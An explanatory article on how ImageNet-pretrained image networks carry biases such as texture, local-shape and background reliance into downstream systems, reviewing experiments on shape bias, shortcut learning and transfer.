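# How ImageNet-pretrained networks pass hidden biases to the systems built on them

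## How a network trained on ImageNet becomes a standard component

Transfer learning means adapting a neural network trained on one task to a different task. In image recognition, the network is usually trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. Developers then adapt it for uses such as driving, radiology and satellite image analysis. The images used in the first training are called the source data, and those used for the new task are called the target data.

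An adapted network keeps much of what it learned in its first training. Some of this is useful for almost any task, such as the ability to detect edges and shapes. Some of it is bias, such as relying on surface texture more than outline, or responding to the lawn behind a dog. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) named the persistence of such biases in the new system "bias transfer".

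### The photographs

"ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means ImageNet-1K, the subset whose classes the organisers of an annual recognition contest fixed in 2012. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. The classes cover the visible world unevenly, with 120 of them being dog breeds.

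ImageNet's builders found candidate pictures by entering each class name and its synonyms into several image search engines, then repeating the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk voted on whether each candidate showed the object. When the builders checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels.

The workers who labeled ImageNet checked only whether the object was in the photograph. A lawn, a caption or a person holding the object could appear in many photographs of a class without making any label wrong. A cue is any visible property that a network can use to decide the class, and a network can learn to use all of them during training.

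### Backbone, features and head

A network trained on ImageNet-1K works in two stages. The backbone passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a list of numbers, called features. In ResNet-50, a 2015 design that is still very common, the list has 2,048 entries. A single final layer, called the head, then turns the features into one score per class. If z is the list of features, the score for class k is w_k · z + b_k, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

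The backbone contains nearly all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers also known as weights. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation lists 25,557,032 parameters for the model. The 1,000-class head has 2,049,000 of them (1,000 × 2,048, plus 1,000 constants), which leaves about 23.5 million for the backbone. Nobody named the features or designed them individually. Training shaped them to tell 1,000 classes apart, and they could come to encode anything in the photographs that helped with that task.

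Suppose an orchard cooperative has 400 photographs of apple leaves, half of them healthy and half with scab, a fungal disease, and wants a phone app to tell them apart. Its developer sets aside 80 photographs for testing and keeps 320 for training. If she trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, she would have to fit more than 23 million weights to 320 pictures, and the network would probably memorise those pictures and do poorly on new ones. So she downloads a ResNet-50 with its ImageNet weights, a file of 97.8 MB, and replaces its 1,000-class head with a two-class head, which has 4,098 weights.

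She can now use either frozen transfer or full fine-tuning. In frozen transfer, she leaves the backbone unchanged, runs each photograph through it once, stores the 2,048 features and fits only the head to them. This is ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes on a laptop. In full fine-tuning, she continues training every layer of the network on her leaves. The backbone's weights are θ, their downloaded values are θ₀, the head is W, and the error on the training photographs is L. Frozen transfer minimises L(θ₀, W) over W alone. Full fine-tuning minimises L(θ, W) over both θ and W, starting from θ = θ₀.

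Whether it is better to freeze the network's features or fine-tune the whole network depends mostly on the number of training images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 datasets, and full fine-tuning beat frozen features in 179 of the 192 combinations. But when they cut the training data to between 47 and 800 images in total, frozen features did about as well or better. The developer has only 320 leaf images, so freezing the features is a reasonable choice.

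Suppose her classifier gets 78 of the 80 test photographs right, and the cooperative releases the app. The app shrinks each new picture, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels, rescales its colours with the constants that PyTorch publishes alongside the weights, and runs the backbone and head. More than 99.9% of the weights in the network on the grower's phone are unchanged from training on ImageNet.

### Why the practice spread

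Researchers did not assume that features learned for one task would work for another. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) gave an early and influential demonstration that they could in *DeCAF*. They trained their own copy of the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, froze it, and fitted simple classifiers to the output of its late layers. With 30 training images per class, this approach reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, an older collection of object photographs. That was 2.6 percentage points above the best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features. The frozen features also beat established methods at distinguishing bird species and recognising scenes.

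Donahue and colleagues then released the code and the weights, which probably mattered as much as the accuracy. Training the network was slow and needed special hardware, but an ordinary eight-core machine could use it to extract features from about 40 images a second. One laboratory could therefore train the network once, and everybody else could use it without repeating the training.

Five years later, a comparison by Kornblith and colleagues made the habit of starting from ImageNet weights close to a rule. A network's ImageNet accuracy predicted its average accuracy on 12 other datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for full fine-tuning. Starting from ImageNet weights beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, and training approached its best accuracy about 17 times faster.

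In the same experiments, ImageNet weights helped little on two datasets. On car models, the best network reached 93.3% with them and 92.7% without them; on aircraft types, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. Training from scratch caught up with as few as 1,600 aircraft photographs. ImageNet weights help most when target data is scarce, which is also when the new data is least able to change what the backbone does.

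### Current use

Newer pretrained weights are now available as alternatives to ImageNet weights. OpenAI trained CLIP to match web images with their captions, and Meta trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images without labels. All three were trained on far larger collections than ImageNet-1K. It is hard to tell how many working systems now use each kind, because download counts combine downloads for finished products with those made by automated software tests.

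Common tools still make ImageNet weights the easy choice. In torchvision, PyTorch's vision library, a developer who doesn't specify weights gets random ones, but choosing "DEFAULT" for ResNet-50 loads weights trained on ImageNet-1K. PyTorch's sample code describes that option as the best available. The timm library, another widely used source of pretrained networks, has its own ImageNet version of ResNet-50. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* lists that model's type as "Image classification / feature backbone", so reuse is part of its stated purpose. A third party has converted the same weights for Keras, another framework, and Hugging Face's *resnet50_a1_in1k* page offers them with either class scores or features as output. Weights from one ImageNet training run can therefore be used in many products, including some whose developers have never looked at the dataset.

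The habit of starting from an ImageNet-pretrained network is best documented in medical imaging. Jonske, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Why does my medical AI look at pictures of birds?* that medical models not trained from scratch typically start from ImageNet. Dovile Juodelyte calls ImageNet pretraining the standard in the field in the abstract of a December 2024 thesis, *From Cats to CTs*.

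For *Intuitions of Machine Learning Researchers about Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification*, Lu, Zając and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners in August 2025 how they had picked the source data for a recent project. 60% said that it was large enough, 53.3% that a pretrained model was ready to use and 46.7% that the community used it widely. Fewer, 40%, cited visual similarity to the target images. One respondent's reason for including a familiar dataset was that "reviewers might ask". Ten of the 15 said they would be likely to choose ImageNet for a task with stained tissue samples. For chest X-rays, eight said they would be likely to choose ImageNet, and thirteen said the same of RadImageNet, a collection of radiology scans.

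A sample of fifteen people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, can't be used to estimate a rate for the profession. The reasons the participants gave are still believable, and hardly any concern what a backbone has learned to respond to.

### What counts as a bias

Here, "bias" means sensitivity to a cue that the task does not warrant. Salman and colleagues give a simple mathematical version for a linear classifier that scores an image x as w · x. Adding a pattern v to the image changes the score by w · v, so the classifier is biased along v if |w · v| is large.

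The formula can't distinguish good sensitivity from bad. Only somebody who knows about apple scab can say that the leaf classifier should respond strongly to olive-brown spots but not to a caption printed across the photograph. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the rule a network is supposed to learn is likewise "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations.

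Bias in this sense differs from unequal performance across groups. The app might do worse on one apple variety because scab looks fainter on that variety, even if it relies on no unwarranted cue. It might also respond strongly to printed text and still be equally accurate on every variety, as long as nobody photographs a leaf with text on it.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy was 41.1% for the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

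### Shortcuts, and the tests that expose them

A spurious cue is a feature that is correlated with a label in the training data but does not make the label true. Relying on such a cue is called shortcut learning, and it works on the training data but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that identified cows by the grass around them, and a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

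In a toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and more pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which one the network was using.

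The new pictures that keep the old arrangement form a matched test, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. The rearranged pictures form a shifted test, because they change the link between cue and label. Most published accuracies come from matched tests.

Experimenters can reveal a shortcut by measuring worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Most of its 4,795 training images show water birds over water or land birds over land, and only 56 show a water bird over land. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

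Measuring worst-group accuracy well depends on someone identifying the right groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset, and most of the existing methods it compared lost considerable worst-group accuracy.

The other measure, common in medicine, is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing yields 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the model tends to score negative cases higher. In *Source Matters* (2024), Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues added a mark to the diseased cases in training and to the healthy cases in a shifted test. An AUC far below 0.5 on that test is strong evidence that the model ranks scans by the mark.

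### Why an inherited bias stays hidden

Sagawa and colleagues put the background cue in Waterbirds into the target data, and a developer who inspects her own photographs has a fair chance of noticing a pattern like that. Salman and colleagues begin with the example of a researcher who combs through a small set of animal pictures, removes the spurious links he finds, and makes sure that every subgroup is included. He then downloads a pretrained network because the set is too small to train on alone. He has checked only the target data. Someone else chose the source data, which in ImageNet's case contains more than a million pictures.

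His test set won't reveal the bias either, because it matches his training pictures. Suppose the backbone under the leaf app responds strongly to printed text, as a network might after seeing many watermarked photographs. If none of the cooperative's 400 pictures has text on it, nothing in training pushes the new head to cancel that response, and the 80 test pictures never trigger it. The app still scores 78 out of 80, and the problem appears only when a grower sends in a picture from a catalogue. If the text does appear, but mostly on the diseased leaves because those pictures came from a printed guide, the response improves the score in both training and testing.

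The accuracy published with the download has the same weakness. PyTorch lists 80.858% for its default ResNet-50, measured on ImageNet-1K. Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the validation photographs by the same procedure as the training set, so a bias that raises accuracy on one will mostly raise it on the other. Networks with similar scores can also have different features. When Kornblith and colleagues varied four settings in how a network trains on ImageNet, its accuracy there changed by less than one percentage point, but its average accuracy on other tasks with frozen features changed by about as much as the gap between the worst and best of their 16 networks.

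PyTorch also warns that the default weights may change between versions of the library. If the cooperative's developer updates the library and retrains with the same line of code, she may get a backbone with different biases, even if the new model still scores 78 out of 80.

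## Texture and local shape in ImageNet networks

The bias researchers most often attribute to ImageNet networks is a reliance on surface texture, such as fur or brickwork, whereas people rely on outline. The claim dates from 2018 and shaped much of the later work on how image networks differ from human vision. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both the claim and the test behind it.

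Who is right matters to anyone who reuses a backbone. Apple scab appears as small spots on a leaf, so a backbone tuned to fine surface detail might suit the orchard app. It could be a poor starting point for a task that depends on recognizing an object's outline when the surface varies.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image in successive layers. Each layer responds to a larger patch of the image than the one before. The usual account in 2018 was that early layers find edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and late layers combine parts into whole objects.

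Some results did not fit that account. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built networks called BagNets, which classify an image from small patches and cannot use long-range spatial relations between them. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had no access to an object's overall outline, but it still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

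That doesn't prove that ordinary networks ignore outlines. To test whether they do, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the outline of one class and the texture of another. They used style transfer, which combines the content of one image with the style of a second. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's features at each location resemble those of, say, a cat photograph, and the overall statistics of the features, regardless of location, resemble those of a close-up of elephant skin. The result is the outline of a cat filled with grey wrinkles.

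A standard ResNet-50 classified the original cat photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1% probability, the patch of skin as an Indian elephant with 81.4%, and the hybrid as an Indian elephant with 63.9%. Its next most probable labels for the hybrid were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

The full test had 1,280 hybrids in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and knife. The experimenters made them from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their "texture" was many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. All four networks had classified every source photograph correctly. Ten people also took the test. They saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them that there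 was no right or wrong answer.

Let n_s be the number of hybrids that a person or network classifies by outline, and n_t the number classified by texture. The score, known as shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The score is the percentage of answers that matched the outline, leaving out every hybrid whose answer matched neither the outline nor the texture. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Three older networks, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, scored 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9%. Another ten people, told to ignore the outlines and answer by texture, still often answered by outline.

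Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network's design was responsible for the bias toward texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. After training on the repainted pictures, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on them, which confirms that the repainting had removed most of the local evidence. The same architecture can favor either texture or shape, depending on its training pictures.

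Training on Open Images, another large set of labelled photographs, produced a similar preference for texture in a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50.

### How training produces the preference

Developers crop and alter the photographs in the dataset before a network trains on them. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured how much these changes matter.

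Hermann and colleagues first asked whether texture is easier for CNNs to learn than shape. One of their datasets consisted of large letters built from small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of tiny Fs. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Their architectures did not prevent them from using shape, so the researchers looked for the cause of the texture bias in ImageNet training.

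Part of the networks' bias toward texture came from random cropping. Standard training cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A small crop from a picture of a dog may contain only fur but is still labeled with the breed. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

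Distorting the training pictures had a larger effect. With random crops still in place, changes of colour, blur and noise together raised shape bias to 36.1%. Hermann and colleagues then required each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph, applied the distortions more often and trained for three times as long, which raised the score to 62.2% without using painting styles. The resulting network also recognised hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes better, with 30.5% accuracy against 22.4% for the standard network, but its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 71.1%. A laboratory that chose between these recipes by ImageNet accuracy would have picked a network with a strong preference for texture. Among 16 high-performing architectures trained with the same settings, however, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

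The training goal also made some difference. A ResNet-50 trained to predict the rotation of each photograph had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained to predict class labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But SimCLR's alterations include heavy colour distortion and blur. When Hermann and colleagues applied the same alterations in ordinary training with labels, shape bias was 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the goal.

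All of these scores measure a complete network, including its head. Hermann and colleagues tested what information the backbone contains by freezing two trained networks and fitting new linear classifiers to the output of their late layers. A classifier fitted to the last convolutional block of ResNet-50 identified a hybrid's texture 80.9% of the time and its outline 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, outline was easier to recover than texture (77.9% against 65.6%).

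Much of the information about outlines is still available to a new head, so it need not have the same preference as the old one. Some of that information is lost when ResNet-50 averages the output of its last block over all positions to produce the 2,048 features that a new head receives, and outlines were harder to recover after that step.

### Removing one cue at a time

The evidence for texture bias comes largely from hybrid pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the way Geirhos and colleagues made and presented those pictures skewed the result.

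Style transfer carries over colours and fragments of outline as well as texture, so a network that answers "chair" to a boat covered in chair texture may be responding to pieces of chairs. The texture also fills the entire frame, including the background, while the outline is in only one place. A CNN adds up evidence across positions, which gives the texture more weight. The human results had a different problem, because people answered by clicking silhouette icons, and anyone unsure of the answer could have matched the outline in the picture to the one on the button.

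An experiment in the original work supports the complaint about the background. Geirhos and colleagues also cut textures to the shape of objects and left the rest of the picture white. The networks' bias toward texture was weaker on these pictures, although Geirhos and colleagues considered them harder to interpret than the hybrids.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may classify a hybrid by its elephant skin because the skin covers so much of the image, yet still recognize an elephant in an ordinary photograph when its skin has been smoothed. They measured reliance by removing one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and recording the remaining accuracy.

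They used 800 photographs, 50 in each of the 16 categories. They applied a bilateral filter to remove texture, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges. They converted the photographs to greyscale to remove colour, and cut each one into square tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up an object's overall layout, which they call global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the object's parts, which they call local shape. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons.

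Except in the last column, each figure in the table is accuracy on altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 |
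| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 | 85.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 |

Shuffling an image's tiles left the basic version of ResNet-50 with only 28% of its accuracy, while smoothing the texture left it with 80%. Each shuffled tile keeps its texture, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network mainly matched textures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely chiefly on local shape.

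The second ResNet-50, from the timm library, has the same architecture but was trained for longer and on much more heavily altered pictures. It kept 62% of its accuracy when the small tiles were shuffled. CLIP did about as well as people. Newer training did not guarantee a better result, however, since the timm versions of EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did worse than the basic ResNet-50.

The comparison between 28% and 80% is uneven because the two treatments differ greatly in strength. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, as measured by their index of fine detail, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, as measured by their index of edges. A network may therefore do worse after the shuffle than after the filter and still depend on both cues.

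Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the tile boundaries from a shuffled picture over the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% with the full shuffle. About half of the loss could come from the lines, though they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, scored 91.1% with the lines and 34.7% with the shuffle, so the lines account for very little of its loss.

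Several of the modern recipes blank out rectangles in the training pictures or paste in pieces of other pictures, which Burgert and colleagues note resembles the shuffle test. The ResNet-50 that kept 62% may have become better at using whole objects, or it may just have benefited from practice with broken-up pictures.

The scoring rule also affects the results slightly. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the top answer regardless of its probability, the basic ResNet-50 reached 36.1% accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle and the modern one reached 66.5%, both still below the human result.

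Texture also matters more when the classes are finer, probably because telling one breed of dog from another takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture, compared with 80% on the 16 broad categories. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes. Zebra, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

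### The trouble with ratios

Both tests have since drawn criticism. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first points out that the shape-bias score doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the outline or the texture. A network that identifies the outline in 8% of the hybrids and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that identifies the outline in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, 80 / (80 + 20), although it recognises one or the other ten times as often.

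Shape bias can also rise merely because a network gets worse at identifying texture. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, it was 21.9% for a network trained on labels and 32.3% for one trained to guess rotations. The rotation network identified the outline in 14.2% of the hybrids, hardly more than the label network's 13.5%. Nearly all of the increase came from its lower rate of correct texture answers, 29.8% compared with 48.2%. Heavy distortion did improve recognition of outlines, raising correct answers from 11.7% to 38.3%.

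Kim and colleagues also found the hybrid images hard for people to interpret. They asked 22 people to name both the outline and the texture, and the answers were right 78% of the time for the outline but only 42% for the texture. A test of preference between two cues requires them to be similarly strong, and in many of these images they aren't.

Another problem comes from reducing the network's 1,000 classes to 16 categories. If a network's top guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not one of the 16 categories, the scoring ignores the first guess and counts "cat" as the answer. With this scoring, the ImageNet CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested identified the outline in 20% of the hybrids and the texture in 30%. When Kim and colleagues counted only the networks' first answers, the figures were 4% and 21%, so on about three quarters of the hybrids the first answer matched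 neither the outline nor the texture.

They criticise Burgert and colleagues' suppression test for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for depending on ratios. The point about texture is consistent with the leftover 52%. The point about ratios has less force here, because Burgert and colleagues also report accuracy on the original photographs. It was above 85% for every network, so none of the ratios comes from a network that recognises almost nothing.

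Kim and colleagues' own test, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue in a separate picture. It uses ten categories that people identify by outline, such as hourglasses, and ten that people identify by surface, such as strawberries. The outline pictures are white contours on black. For the texture pictures, a program cuts patches from the interior of the object and rearranges them. If r_i is the rank that the network gives the correct class for picture i, out of all its classes, the network's sensitivity to a cue over N pictures is

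sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i.

Kim and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to outline and to texture separately. A correct answer ranked first adds 1 to the sum for that cue, one ranked second adds 1/2, and one ranked hundredth adds 1/100. They then divide one sensitivity by the total of both to obtain a preference. Because each cue has its own sensitivity, a network that is weak on both has two low numbers.

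On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, whereas it had scored 0.77 on the hybrids. Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their ImageNet training. Recipes that blend pictures or mask parts of them raised sensitivity to both outline and texture. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny perturbations designed to fool it, raised neither, although on the hybrids it had appeared to shift networks towards shape more than methods designed for that purpose. Versions with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally more sensitive to both cues.

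The case for REFINED-BIAS is partly circular. Kim and colleagues validated it by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape raised its shape scores, and they criticised Burgert and colleagues' test for failing the same check. That check is valid only if the methods work as intended. REFINED-BIAS also measures what a network can recognise from a single cue, in categories chosen because one cue is enough. Ordinary photographs contain both shape and texture, so a balanced result on single-cue pictures doesn't show which cue determines the network's answer when both are present.

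Even so, its figures fit the older finding in one respect, because people did better with outlines than with textures, while the networks did the reverse. The CNNs named 46% of the outline pictures and 63% of the texture pictures correctly, while people named 99% and 87%. The size of the gap between people and networks means little, since people chose from a short list and the networks from all their classes, and white contours on black look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

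The claim still supported after the dispute is more modest than the one from 2018. Older ImageNet networks rely on local detail more than people do, and how much more depends on the training recipe and the test. Whether to call that detail "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition, since a 37-pixel tile showing an eye and some fur contains both. The recipe matters in practice because one set of ResNet-50 weights can keep more than twice as much accuracy as another when an image's tiles are shuffled.

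### Whether the reliance reaches new tasks

None of those results describes a network after a developer has adapted it. Geirhos and colleagues did test their shape-trained backbones on object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. They trained the same detector with each of four ResNet-50 backbones on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard detection dataset. They measured mAP50, an average precision score that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

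The detector scored 70.7 with an ordinary ImageNet backbone and 74.0 with one trained on both the original and the repainted photographs. Training the second backbone further on the originals raised the score to 75.1. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain to the backbone's greater reliance on shape, since a bounding box has to follow an object's outline.

Their remaining result makes that explanation doubtful. The backbone trained only on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81% but scored 70.6, no better than the ordinary backbone. It was much worse at recognising natural photographs (60.2% on ImageNet, against 76.1%), which may have cancelled a benefit from shape. But the better backbones had also trained on twice as many pictures, and the extra variety alone could explain their advantage. The experiment shows that a different backbone can improve a detector, but not that the ordinary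 backbone passed on a reliance on texture, because nobody measured how much the finished detectors relied on texture or shape.

The training details in the same work help show how durable such habits are. Geirhos and colleagues write that they used ImageNet pretraining throughout. If so, the network with the 81% shape bias began as an ordinary ImageNet network, and its bias changed when they retrained every layer on more than a million repainted pictures. Training on both repainted pictures and ordinary photographs reduced the network's error score on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 76.7 to 69.3. Further training on the ordinary photographs alone raised it to 73.8, undoing more than half of the improvement.

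Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested whether this kind of robustness survives adaptation. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained on deliberately distorted ImageNet pictures, and a Swin Transformer of similar size, which uses attention to relate patches of the image to each other. They adapted each backbone to a new task and measured what share of its score it lost when they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow.

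The robustness carried over in frozen transfer. Noise lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's object detection score by 36.1%, and that of the better of the two robust versions by 16.4%. On segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, noise lowered the ordinary network's score by 49.0% and the robust networks' scores by 17.8% and 20.1%.

After full fine-tuning, the two robust networks still did better than the ordinary one on detection and segmentation, and the Swin Transformer did best. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite what a network learned from distorted pictures but can't change its architecture, which would explain the Swin Transformer's success. But developers usually train Swin networks on heavily altered pictures, so the architecture may not be the only reason.

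Robustness to noise and snow is indirect evidence about a network's reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that noise and snow damage surfaces more than outlines, so a network that relies on shape should withstand them better. Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that training on repainted pictures may improve robustness whether or not it increases reliance on shape. Yamada and Otani's results show that a backbone's response to image detail can persist after adaptation, and does so more reliably when the backbone is frozen.

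Supplementary experiments by Burgert and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They ran their suppression tests on ResNet-50 networks for five medical datasets and five collections of aerial and satellite photographs, comparing training from scratch with fine-tuning from ImageNet weights. When trained from scratch, the medical networks generally depended most on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The aerial networks depended on texture more than the networks for everyday photographs did, which makes sense because their classes include fields and residential areas.

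Pretraining on ImageNet left these profiles broadly the same. On aerial photographs, the pretrained networks lost up to 7% more performance when shape was disrupted and up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed. Pretraining thus made them rely less on texture, the opposite of what the 2018 claim would suggest. The medical results varied. Pretraining made the blood-cell network more sensitive to shuffled tiles and the stained-tissue network more sensitive to smoothed texture.

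ImageNet weights measurably affected which cues the fine-tuned networks used, but the new task had more influence. Relying on texture is not a fault in the networks fine-tuned on aerial images, because the pattern of a field is a large part of what makes it a field. Burgert and colleagues fine-tuned all of the pretrained networks, so their results may not hold when the pretrained weights are kept frozen.

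## Backgrounds, accompanying objects and watermarks

A network can learn from an object's surroundings as well as its texture and local shape, because people tend to photograph each kind of object in a few settings. Fish often appear in water or in an angler's hands, and sled dogs often appear in snow.

Ordinary probability explains how the surroundings become evidence. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of huskies and beagles, with snow in 60% of the husky pictures and 5% of the beagle pictures. By Bayes' rule,

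P(husky | snow) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92.

A network that predicts "husky" whenever it detects snow is right on 92% of the snowy pictures without using the dog's appearance. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error, so it strengthens features that respond to snow as well as those that respond to muzzles and ears. Random cropping probably adds to the effect, as it does with texture, because some crops of a husky photograph contain only snow.

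In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found signs of this in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They recorded its "Siberian husky" score for every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Pictures of several dogs pulling a sled, which belong to a separate class, and pictures with snowy backgrounds both scored extremely high. But we can't tell from ordinary photographs how much the snow contributes, because the dogs and the snow usually appear together.

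### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 450 test pictures in each. ImageNet supplies a rectangle around the object in many of its photographs, and a program called GrabCut traced the object's outline. The researchers then checked the test pictures by hand and discarded the bad cutouts.

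They made background-only pictures by covering the rectangle that contained the object with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same photograph. They avoided software that generates a plausible filling, since it might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They also pasted each object onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. To find out how much of it an ordinary network uses, Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on whole photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two versions of ResNet-50: the usual ImageNet network and one trained on only the nine broad classes.

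| Test pictures | Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background alone | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |

Cutting and pasting objects lowers accuracy by itself. The pretrained network lost 14 points when objects were moved to backgrounds of the right class, so comparing the last row with the first would exaggerate the effect of the background. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the drop between the last two rows, which is 6.0 points for the pretrained network and 14.3 for the other network. Across five pretrained networks, this drop ranged from 6 to 14 points, and accuracy on backgrounds alone ranged from 12% to 21%.

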